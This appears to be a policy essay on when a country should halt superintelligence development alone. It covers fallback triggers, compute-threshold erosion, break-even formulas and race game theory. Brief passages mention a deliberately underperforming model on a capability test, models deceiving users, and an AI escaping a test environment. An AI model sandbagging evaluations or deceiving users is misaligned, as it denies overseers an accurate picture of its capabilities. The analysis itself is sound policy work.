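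Hostile acts are also weak evidence that negotiations have stalled. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting still went ahead. Leaders' statements are not much better as evidence, because they can change within months. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but by November he was speaking of joint guardrails.

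The obvious candidate to rule on such disputes is the foreign ministry, which also runs the talks. It can delay a finding that the talks have stalled to protect its work, or provoke a walkout if its government wants to be free of the limits. An international body that works by consensus would be worse. Løvold notes that consensus gives states intent on blocking progress a de facto veto, and a stalling country could use that veto to block a finding that it was stalling.

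A missed ratification is easier to date if the treaty sets a deadline. But ratification comes only after signature, and neither of these negotiations has produced anything to sign.

### A capability measurement

A provision could instead take effect when an AI system passes a test, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack or a piece of AI research without human help. This would tie the fallback to the danger that motivates the halt. Government evaluators would be the natural choice to judge the results, but Chatham House points out that regulators largely lack the computing resources to assess frontier models independently and depend on developers' own reports or on voluntary access. Chatham House also believes that China cannot accept provisions that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

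The evaluators would therefore have the clearest view of models from the country that had halted, where capabilities should be changing least. A foreign developer could stay below the trigger by not releasing its best system, or by releasing a version that deliberately does badly on the test. A missed alarm could be disastrous, so the test should be one that a system passes well before it becomes dangerous. Such a test would raise more false alarms, because systems that score well on a test do not always perform as well outside it.

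People can disagree about what happened even after a real event. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones in Libya might have attacked retreating soldiers without an operator directing them, but specialists disputed whether the drones had acted autonomously. If states had agreed to treat the first use of such a weapon as proof that diplomacy was too slow, they would have spent the following years debating whether it had been used.

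With AI, the alarm is more likely to come too early to show whether talks have stalled. The cyberattacks by OpenAI agents that Amodei described in September happened before the American–Chinese dialogue was announced. A provision triggered by an AI system attacking outsiders without instructions would have taken effect before the diplomats' first meeting.

Negotiations can go well or badly whether or not a dangerous model has appeared, so a test for dangerous models is better evidence of how much time negotiators have left than of whether talks have stalled. It therefore makes more sense to use the test to shorten a deadline or tighten the limits on development than to lift those limits. If a rival's systems became dangerous and the halting country responded by resuming its own development, there would soon be two dangerous programmes. Someone who mainly fears domination by the rival may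 accept that, but the legislature should decide the matter openly because a technical test cannot settle it.

### A change in the gap between countries

Many politicians care less about how advanced AI is than about which country is ahead. They might accept a halt that ends if their country's lead falls below, say, three months. Intelligence agencies would probably estimate the lead using secret evidence that few others could check, and the government receiving the estimate might already want a particular answer.

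They would first have to decide which gap to measure. The six-month American lead estimated in 2025 was in models. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, AsiaOne reported. Meanwhile, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington had sought the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. These judgements could all be sincere, because each concerns a different gap, whether in models, chips or wider influence. A clause that mentioned only "the lead" would let each side choose which gap to measure.

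There is a deeper problem when a country halts alone. Its lead shrinks because it has stopped, whatever happens in the talks. With a lead of L months, development at a fraction f of the old pace and a margin of m months to protect, the formula for when a follower draws level becomes

time until the trigger takes effect = (L − m) / (1 − f).

A leader with a six-month lead who wants to keep a three-month margin can stop completely for three months or work at half pace for six. The formula assumes that the rival keeps a constant pace. In practice, this trigger sets a very short deadline that depends on the rival's progress and would pass long before anyone could negotiate a treaty.

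The rival can manipulate the date as well. It can hide its best models to keep the other country halted, or exaggerate its progress to end the halt. A single impressive release could cause a false alarm, and the halting country would then give up its limits over a gap that might have closed within weeks. If the alarm came too late, the country could find itself behind a rival that had not halted.

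The weapons talks can't be used to test this trigger because they involve 128 parties and many kinds of weapon, so there is no single gap to track.

### How delay weakens a compute threshold

How far a compute threshold loosens during a stall depends on how fast training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, between the older threefold estimate and MIRI's range of 16-fold to 60-fold. At the sixfold rate, after t years of unrestricted research, a run at a threshold C achieves what would at the start have needed

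C × 6^t.

After a two-year stall, a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match the capability that would have taken 36 times as much compute, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, when the stall began. Negotiators would have to lower the ceiling to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP to keep capability at the intended level.

Lowering the ceiling on training would disrupt other parts of the agreement. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips, which would need about two years to reach the original ceiling, could reach the new one in about 20 days. The cluster size at which monitoring begins would therefore have to fall too, or the agreement would ban training runs that nobody was watching for. Inspectors would then have to find and check many more, smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues also warn that delay makes hardware more likely to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks more likely to loosen,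 which would make inspection even harder.

How often the parties need to revise the threshold depends on how much drift they will tolerate. If they want a run at the limit never to achieve more than k times what they intended, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, they have to revise the threshold every ln k / ln g years. The table applies this formula to each of the estimated rates.

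| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the limit permits twice as much | Time until it permits ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

Diplomatic calendars are slower than this. The weapons experts' two sessions in 2026 began about six months apart, in March and at the end of August. At the sixfold rate, a threshold set at the first session would have been almost two and a half times too loose by the second. For AI talks, a revision every quarter is a reasonable minimum, though at the higher estimates the threshold would still become more than twice too loose between revisions.

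Negotiators are unlikely to reopen a hard-won FLOP limit four times a year. They could instead define the limit as a level of capability, based on a list of reference models, and have technical staff calculate the corresponding FLOP figure each quarter and again on the day of signature. The staff would need to know developers' latest training methods, which companies guard closely. A ceiling that fell automatically on a fixed schedule would be simpler, but estimates of training efficiency gains range from threefold to 60-fold a year, so any schedule chosen now could be badly wrong.

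A country that has already halted faces the same erosion at home. Restricting domestic research helps only partly, because the country's developers can still read published foreign research. The regulator therefore needs the power to lower the national threshold while talks continue, whether or not the other side does the same.

### Combining deadlines with evidence of progress

A workable trigger can set deadlines for negotiators to produce specific documents. For example, six months after a national halt begins, the law could require a published mandate, accepted by the other government, to negotiate binding limits. After a year it could require a joint draft that contains a compute ceiling and a right of inspection, and after two years a signed treaty. Missing any deadline would open a review with a fixed end date. An independent panel with access to classified evidence would decide whether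 negotiations had stalled, so that neither the negotiators nor the other government could block the finding.

These dates are tight enough that negotiations as long as those for the Non-Proliferation Treaty would miss the two-year date even if they were going to succeed. That is tolerable if missing a date leads only to a review and the limits stay in force during the review. Evidence of a dangerous capability or a rapidly closing gap could bring the next review forward to within 30 days.

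The weapons talks would have failed the six-month test in 2014. They would also fail it today, because the November mandate leaves open whether the result will be binding. The same test for the American–Chinese dialogue would fall due in late March 2027, counting from the September announcement. A working hotline and an exchange of testing methods by then would be useful but not enough to pass. A government could still stall by accepting the mandate and then refusing inspections for years, which the one-year test is meant to catch.

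## Deciding whether to halt alone

A government that has waited for a treaty without getting one can still stop its own companies from building superintelligence, and one that followed *A Narrow Path* would do so before talks began. Either way, it gives up some chance of building superintelligence first in return for some chance that nobody builds it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and even the campaign group PauseAI asks primarily for a treaty that China would sign. But if a country adopts national limits and the treaty never arrives, it has halted alone, whatever supporters of the limits intended.

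### The break-even chance

Suppose that two countries could build superintelligence and that the one making the decision is ahead. Its choice depends on three probabilities and three values:

- p is the chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first.
- q is the chance of catastrophe if its rival does.
- s is the chance that the rival also stops, or that somebody stops it.
- W, S and R are the values of winning safely, of a shared halt and of a safe win by the rival. Catastrophe has a value of zero.

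Racing gives the leader an expected value of (1 − p)·W. Halting alone is better when

s·S + (1 − s)(1 − q)·R > (1 − p)·W,

which happens once s passes a break-even level of

[(1 − p)·W − (1 − q)·R] / [S − (1 − q)·R].

The values W = 1, S = 0.9 and R = 0.3 describe a government that would like to win, would lose little from a shared halt, and regards life under a rival's superintelligence as bad but much better than extinction. If it puts p at 20% and q at 30%, it should halt alone only if it is at least 86% sure that the rival will stop. This break-even level falls to 47% if the government puts both risks at 50%, and to 8% if it puts both at 90%. The table also gives the break-even level for governments that fear a rival's victory more (R = 0) or less (R = 0.6).

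| Risk if the leader builds (p) | Risk if the rival builds (q) | Break-even s, R = 0 | Break-even s, R = 0.3 | Break-even s, R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Two people who agree about China can still disagree about whether to halt alone if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 90%. Their opinion of Chinese rule also matters, but less than their estimate of this risk.

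At a risk of 10%, racing is worth 0.9 to the leader, the same as a shared halt. At lower risks, a leader with these values would keep going even if its rival had already stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss such a case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that people who expect countries to defect from a ban are imagining a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some states might take that gamble, but they consider the real odds far worse.

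Even a state that takes the danger seriously can choose to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes an America that is 90% confident it can control superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, and regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. By its own estimates, America has a 90% chance of avoiding both outcomes if it builds and an 80% chance if it halts, so it builds and accepts a 10% risk to everyone on Earth. It would halt only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%.

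### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the leader is certain to win if it races. If its chance of winning is only w, the break-even s is multiplied by w. With w at 70%, the 86% in the example above falls to 60%. In this model, a narrow lead strengthens the case for halting, because racing is worth less to a country that may well lose, although people often cite a narrow lead as a reason not to halt.

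Racing could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the data centres before anyone finishes building it. If racing carried a 10% chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe, the 86% would fall to 74%. A country that halted might also go to war to stop a rival that had not. Katzke and Futerman add that a controlled superintelligence would put enormous power in the hands of the few people who ran it, which for a democracy makes W smaller than it looks.

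Other omissions make halting alone less attractive. The chance s has to be the chance that every rival country that could build superintelligence stops. If there are two such rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that both stop is 64%. It also has to count only real halts, since a government could announce a halt and continue in secret.

A government can slow down, or stop for a few months and then reconsider, but the formula allows only a single irreversible choice between racing and stopping. It also treats s as a fixed fact about the rival, although the leader's own behaviour may change it.

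### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look like an arms race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. In a stag hunt, an agreement to stop can hold without punishments if each side trusts the other to keep it.

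*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how the level of risk determines which game the countries are in. The post assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe passes 10%. That ratio is equivalent to S = 0.9, the top row of the table above. The crossover comes at 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and at 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. How much a country would hate to lose doesn't change the crossover, but it affects how sure the country must be before it halts first.

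Katzke and Futerman also model the race as a trust dilemma. The payoffs that fit their description are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If x is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back yields 10x on average and racing yields 1 + x, so a state should hold back once x exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold is low because they chose to make mutual restraint ten times as good as a race. Their general point is sounder than the number. The worse a race would be for everyone, the less sure a state needs to be that its rival will hold back, so inspections can be useful without being perfect.

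*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, reaches a more cautious conclusion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In the paper's model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but both countries may still accelerate. The model also assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI. This rules out a halt, so the result applies better to an agreed slowdown. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, finds that including cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment in the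 analysis could create conditions for cooperation.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a larger catastrophe would not restrain countries once a race is under way. An uncontrolled AGI would harm both sides whoever built it, so each side expects the same harm whether it deploys or waits, and the harm does not affect its choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries deploy even though they expect a net loss. This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they would leave the winner's prize intact.

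The same thing happens in the break-even formula if s is zero and the two risks are equal. Halting is then worth (1 − p)·R and racing (1 − p)·W, so a country that prefers its own victory races whether p is 1% or 99%. But at a risk of 90%, raising s, the chance that the rival stops, from zero to 8% is enough to reverse the result. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate by default and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Countries that believe this will race, which is a reason to work on changing the belief. Tan's remedies are liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize, which would raise R.

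Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, uses nearly the same phrase to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) called a race to AGI "a suicide race" when a commission advised Congress to fund one. He argues that whoever gets AGI first will lose control of it, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*. On this view, p and q are close to 1, so racing is worth almost nothing and even a small chance of a shared halt justifies stopping. He also expects China to hold back, because its government would not want to lose control either.

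That last step is the weak one. Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, but a speech is poor evidence of what China would do if it were about to take the lead. An American halt will not persuade Chinese leaders to stop if they see the odds as 95 to 5, though they might stop without being asked if they see the odds as Tegmark does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows when one country's halt would lead the other to halt too. Two of the researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but pausing makes a country less likely to win. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, and calculate how high C must be before each country prefers to pause. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all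 race with little doubt that superintelligence is possible.

| Leader's chance of winning if both race | C at which the leader pauses even if the follower races | C at which the follower pauses once the leader has |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no real leader) | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

In an even race, neither country pauses first unless it considers catastrophe about nine times as bad as winning is good, although both would pause together at a much lower ratio. A clear leader has more reason to pause first. If catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If catastrophe is four times as bad, the follower pauses too.

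These thresholds are probably too low for a real halt. In the model, a leader that pauses still wins 62% of the time in the 88% case, because pausing only handicaps it. A law that stopped development until China signed a treaty would push that figure towards zero, and the leader's threshold would rise without limit. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing easier. Doubling the model's uncertainty lowers the even-race threshold from 8.9 to 2.2. Rapid progress in AI removes that doubt, so it makes a lone halt harder to justify to a government that mainly wants to win.

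### Spending the lead early

A lead also gives a country time to be careful, and it loses that time if it uses up the lead by halting early. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work on AI races starts from. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between them.

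If the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ can afford a safety level of

Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

To overtake a leader whose safety level is x, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just below x − Δ, and it could then expect to gain no more than that. If it stays behind, it can expect x(1 − e). Overtaking gives the follower no advantage as long as x is at most Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/e and still win.

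At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader pauses until its lead is 0.3 and the race then resumes, the chance rises to 70%. This is a serious objection to halting alone early if the halt then fails. The halt could still make up for the lost lead by reducing enmity. If enmity fell to 0.5, the risk would return to 40%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and that letting teams know each other's capabilities can too. With two teams, full enmity, and capability levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable anyone is and 67% if everybody knows. This seems to count against inspections, which Katzke and Futerman want as a basis for trust. Inspections can be compatible with this finding if inspectors report whether a country has stopped training large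 models and reveal as little as possible about how good its existing ones are.

### How far ahead the United States is

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the six-month estimate from Scher and colleagues is still a reasonable working figure for released models. Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, according to an Anthropic policy paper described in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between unreleased models, so the true lead could be several months longer or shorter.

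The lead in computing power is much larger. Astral Codex Ten put the American advantage at about tenfold in November 2025. An analysis that Anthropic cited in 2026 projected that the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would be 4% of Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027, so the gap would grow from 25-fold to 50-fold. The gap between the two countries' AI developers is smaller than the gap between these two chip companies, because Chinese developers also use American chips.

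A tenfold lead in compute produces only a six-month lead in models, for several reasons. Anthropic blames chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. More efficient training methods also help a follower catch up. Even without smuggling or copying, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be about 25 months behind if training efficiency improved threefold a year, and only about seven months behind if it improved 60-fold. American companies also divide their chips among several competing laboratories and use many of them to serve customers.

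Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and has an interest in blaming their success on smuggling and copying. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Even if that is right, estimates of each factor's contribution are too uncertain to predict how much Chinese progress would slow if America stopped.

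If a country halts alone, its lead in models is the better guide to how soon China would catch up, and its lead in compute to how fast China could advance after that. A country that stops training but keeps its chip controls could lose its lead in models within months and still leave its rival without enough chips to go much further. The halting country would also keep its own chips, which it could use to catch up if it resumed training.

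### The case against, premise by premise

MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, considers a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and then continue as before. It is hard to dispute that the second country would catch up, but the claim that it would then continue as before assumes it could keep up its pace without a leader to follow.

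Suppose that superintelligence is two years of work beyond the present American frontier and China is six months behind. If America halts and China keeps its present pace, superintelligence arrives after two and a half years instead of two. If China slows by 10% once it has no American work left to copy, superintelligence arrives after about two years and nine months. If China slows by half, it arrives after four and a half years. The halt could delay superintelligence by six months to more than two years, depending on how much China would slow down, which nobody has measured well. China would build it in each case, so the delay is most valuable to someone who fears the technology more than they fear China.

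The slowdown might also fade. Followers can copy today's best models for some time after the leader stops, and once ahead they would build up their own research. MIRI warns that few people can advance frontier AI, and that if a handful of them moved to a country outside a halt, they would strengthen its programme disproportionately. A government could discourage them from leaving, but some would probably go.

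MIRI next argues that partial adoption raises the danger for everyone, because the most cautious countries slow down and the least cautious take the lead. In the formula, this means that q is larger than p. The effect on the decision is small. With p at 50%, raising q from 50% to 90% moves the break-even s only from 47% to 54%, because the halting country already placed a low value on its rival's victory. The argument is stronger for countries with friendly rivals, since they have more to lose if a rival's project goes wrong. It also assumes that the country that halts is the more careful one, and Chinese officials may not see America that way.

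Some critics object that a pause would harm the safety research it is meant to make time for. Researchers learn by testing their ideas on new models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would confine them to old ones. Before large language models, the critics argue, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and much of their theoretical work turned out to be of little use. They also expect research to continue in secret or move to countries with weaker rules. If they are right, a pause would do little to reduce p and might raise it.

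This objection was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. Models in 2026 can carry out long tasks on their own and sometimes deceive their users, so researchers could study many of the relevant problems for years without a more capable system. A halt modelled on MIRI's draft would let them keep using existing models. The objection still applies to problems that appear only in more powerful systems, and nobody can say in advance how many there are.

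The most sweeping objection is that pausing is a dominated strategy, meaning that a country always does better by racing. Supporters of this view argue that a race to superintelligence may end permanently once somebody wins. During the Cold War, each side could punish the other later for cheating, but a country that had already lost control of its future could not. Inspectors would also struggle to distinguish secret work on superintelligence from ordinary software research. Since nobody knows the probabilities, they conclude, a government should race because it would regret that choice least in the worst case.

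In the strict sense, the claim is false for anyone who prefers a shared halt to the gamble of racing, because they do better by halting if the rival halts. With the values used above, that is anyone who puts the risk above 10%.

The rule of least regret does not settle the choice either. If both risks are known to be 50%, a country that halts while its rival races gets 0.15 instead of 0.5, a regret of 0.35. A country that races although its rival would have stopped gets 0.5 instead of 0.9, a regret of 0.4, so the rule favours halting. At risks of 20% and 30%, it clearly favours racing. If the risks could be anything from zero to 100%, the largest possible regret is 1 for halting and 0.9 for racing, so the rule again favours racing. But this last result depends on valuing a safe victory (W = 1) above a shared halt (S = 0.9), and the two options would tie if both outcomes were valued equally.

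### Halting for less than the lead

Many of these objections assume that the halt lasts until the rival has overtaken the leader. A shorter halt can keep the leader ahead. The leading government halts for less time than its lead, invites the rival to match it, and resumes if the rival refuses. This resembles the conditional commitment that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which one side promises to cooperate if the other does.

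The calculation changes because the leader can still win after a refusal. Let p′ be the risk of catastrophe if it resumes with a smaller lead. Provided the leader prefers a shared halt to resuming, the temporary halt is worthwhile once the chance that the rival joins exceeds

(p′ − p)·W / [S − (1 − p′)·W].

If the smaller lead raises the risk from 20% to 25%, the leader needs at least a 33% chance that the rival will join, compared with 86% for an open-ended halt. If the risk rises from 50% to 55%, the leader needs 11% instead of 47%. If the pause gives researchers enough time to make the risk lower than it would have been without a pause, a government that ignores what it loses by delaying should halt even if it is sure that the rival will refuse.

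A three-month halt can be justified by a lower chance of a rival joining than a three-year halt, but a rival is also less likely to join in that time. It may prefer to wait, knowing that the leader plans to resume. No government could negotiate a treaty in three months, but a rival could announce a matching pause or let inspectors into its largest data centres. The leader would do better to ask for a step of that size.

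Halting first may make the rival more willing to halt too. It shows that the leader takes the danger seriously, and it temporarily removes the rival's fear of losing, which in a stag hunt is its main reason to race. But it also gives away something the leader could have traded, although the leader can still threaten to resume if the halt has a fixed end. There is little evidence about which effect would be stronger between the United States and China.

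The leader also has to choose when to use its lead. Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. A longer lead would allow a longer pause close to the point of greatest danger. But waiting for a longer lead means continuing the development that creates the danger, and a government that believes Amodei's warning of September 2026 can't count on still having time to pause in 2028. If it acts now, with a lead of only six months, it could repeat the offer only a few times.

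## Choosing which national measures to keep, and on what conditions

A government whose rival has refused to join its halt may decide to resume training large models, but it does not have to end the other measures from the first phase of its plan. By then its companies may be guarding their models against theft, reporting accidents, registering their chips and admitting outside testers, and most of this is useful even if no other country does the same. If the fallback provision treats the halt and these measures as a single package, the government has to either give up the useful measures or keep a halt it no longer wants.

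### Restraints that enforce themselves

Four quantities help to sort the measures:

- b is the benefit at home, whatever other countries do.
- c is the cost of running the measure.
- d is the ground lost to a rival that does not adopt it.
- m is the extra benefit if the rival does adopt it.

A country should keep a measure without reciprocity if

b > c + d.

If a measure fails this test but b + m is greater than c, it is worth having only when the rival adopts it too.

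Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, makes a similar distinction in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026). A pause requires each country to give up an advantage now on the assumption that its rivals are doing the same, so it fails once any country suspects another of cheating. Amir prefers restraints that are "self-enforcing" because each country gains from them regardless of what the others do. He proposes crisis channels between the major powers and a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force.

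A crisis channel doesn't quite fit that description, because it is almost useless to a country unless the other side answers. But it costs little and nobody gains by disconnecting it, so it is likely to last once both sides have set it up.

Human control of lethal force is a harder case. Amir argues that a military whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself first. This is persuasive for the decision to start an attack, where a mistake could begin a war and a few minutes' delay usually does little harm, but less so for defence against a swarm of drones. Amir himself observes that AI shortens crisis decisions from hours to minutes, and a commander who needs a person to approve every shot could lose a ship to an enemy that doesn't wait for approval.

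Suppose the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation is 5 and the burden of running human approval is 1. If slower reactions add 2 to the burden, the rule passes the test. If they add 6, it fails, and the country needs its rivals to accept the rule too. Governments' actions fit this mixed result. Trump and Xi could agree in conversation that humans should be involved in military decisions, but the United States voted against negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. It may simply dislike being bound to do what it already intends to do, but a rule with no drawbacks would probably have met less resistance.

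A measure can therefore be self-enforcing in only some of its uses, so part of it may be worth keeping even if the whole is not.

### Sorting the first-phase measures

Security for model weights passes the test easily. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Protecting the weights slows a company's own researchers a little but gives a rival no advantage. This security matters even more during a halt, because a country that has stopped training can't replace a stolen model with a better one.

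Incident reporting is also worth keeping, as long as the reports are confidential. Scher and colleagues include private information-sharing between AI laboratories and key officials among the measures a government could adopt today, along with plans for responding to particular kinds of incident. A government learns from such reports what is going wrong in its own country, which is useful whatever happens abroad. Public reports would be riskier, since a detailed account of how an AI system escaped its test environment could help someone repeat it.

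Outside testing costs a country almost none of its lead if the company can keep working while testers examine its model. If the company has to wait for their approval before its next training run, each wait uses up part of the lead. Blocking a model also achieves less when rivals have similar ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Amir reports that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and that it noted the vulnerability in question could already be reproduced in rival systems. A country acting alone can therefore justify requiring companies to admit testers more easily than it can justify a long suspension.

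Chip registration helps a government find out where its most important AI equipment has gone. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, aims to stop such diversion. The United States is pursuing it without China's agreement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing more advanced AI. Even so, a register would help in later talks. If a government abandoned it during a two-year stall, inspectors under an eventual treaty would have to trace every chip sold in those two years.

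A cap on training compute fails the test for most governments because it would put them so far behind a rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that countries invest so heavily in AI because it could significantly amplify a state's power. Only a government that considers the risk of catastrophe very high, or expects its rival to adopt a cap too, would keep a strict one alone.

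Research bans are the hardest measures to decide whether to keep. A government that keeps one may fall behind a rival that continues the research, but a government that drops one cannot withdraw discoveries once others have read them. A training cap lifted for six months can be restored for later runs, whereas methods published during a six-month lapse in a research ban will weaken every future compute threshold.

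A leading country benefits from keeping its methods for efficient training secret even if its rival publishes everything. Restrictions on publication are therefore worth keeping even if the rival doesn't adopt them, but a ban on the research itself is not. Secrecy can hurt diplomacy, though, because a rival that can no longer read American papers may suspect that American laboratories are racing in private.

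### Unconditional promises and free riders

A government can make three kinds of commitment. An unconditional commitment keeps a measure in place whatever other governments do. A conditional commitment depends on what they do. In a matching commitment, a government takes a small step, waits for another government to take an equal step in reply, and then takes the next.

A country that halts unconditionally gives a rival part of what it wants without getting anything in return. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter described this problem after the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, in non-essential aerosols from April 1979. The ban cut the American share of world emissions from about 50% to roughly 20%. They thought it had given the rest of the world a "free ride" and might have seriously eroded America's bargaining leverage, because most of the remaining damage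 now came from countries that had promised nothing. Governments still agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, but only in 1987, eight years after the ban.

Economists disagree about whether a unilateral step helps. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) finds that one country's unilateral cut lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself and can even raise them. In Brandt's (2013) model, by contrast, a credible unilateral cut shows other countries that the damage is severe, so they cut more too.

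An American halt might work as Brandt describes, because American officials can learn about unreleased models that Chinese officials have never seen. If they stopped a profitable industry after seeing those models, China would have some reason to think the danger was real. That reason would be weaker if America lost little by halting, or seemed to be using the halt to hold China back.

### Conditional promises and automatic lapses

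The leading country can remove a rival's incentive to free ride by making its own halt conditional on the rival's. Suppose the rival values a shared halt at 3, racing while the leader halts at 5, and a race between both countries at 1. If the leader promises to halt whatever happens, the rival gains more by racing (5) than by halting (3), so it refuses to sign the agreement. If the leader will halt only while the rival does too, racing is worth only 1 to the rival, so it signs. But a rival worried enough about superintelligence to value racing alone at only 2 would sign with or without the condition.

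The condition works only if the rival believes the leader would resume. A government that has told its public that superintelligence would probably kill everyone can't convincingly threaten to build it. It would do better to make promises and threats it would be willing to carry out, such as tightening its cap further if the rival joins or withholding trade benefits if it doesn't.

An automatic expiry date seems to make the threat to end the halt credible, because nobody has to decide to carry it out. It also means each side must expect the other to start racing on that date. Companies would hire researchers and reserve chips months beforehand, and a rival that saw this would prepare as well. If the law gave negotiators 24 months and they needed 26, the race would begin two months before the treaty was ready and might prevent them from finishing it.

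A conditional offer to halt an activity can cause a rush to do more of it before the halt begins. The Soviet Union offered in March 1958 to stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did, and the moratorium began seven months later, after "many hurried tests", according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

Two conditional promises can also leave each government waiting for the other to move first. If America promises to cap training when China does, and China promises the same, both can keep their word forever while neither caps anything. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes making such mutually conditional promises binding. For AI, both governments could deposit their promises with a neutral body, under a rule that the caps take effect together once the two sets of conditions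 are compatible.

### Matching one step at a time

In a 1962 book, the psychologist Charles Osgood set out a way to start cooperating without a treaty or much trust, which he called "Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction", or GRIT. One side takes a conciliatory step that is small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, according to the Belfer Center. It then takes more or less risk in later steps depending on how far the other side has reciprocated. Osgood also advised varying the steps so that a refusal in one area would not end the whole effort.

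President Kennedy knew Osgood's work and tried something similar in 1963. Russia Matters reports that the American and Soviet governments consulted informally before announcing the steps that followed, but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". Hostility between the two countries eased markedly, which helped prepare the way for negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only months earlier, so the improvement can't all be due to GRIT.

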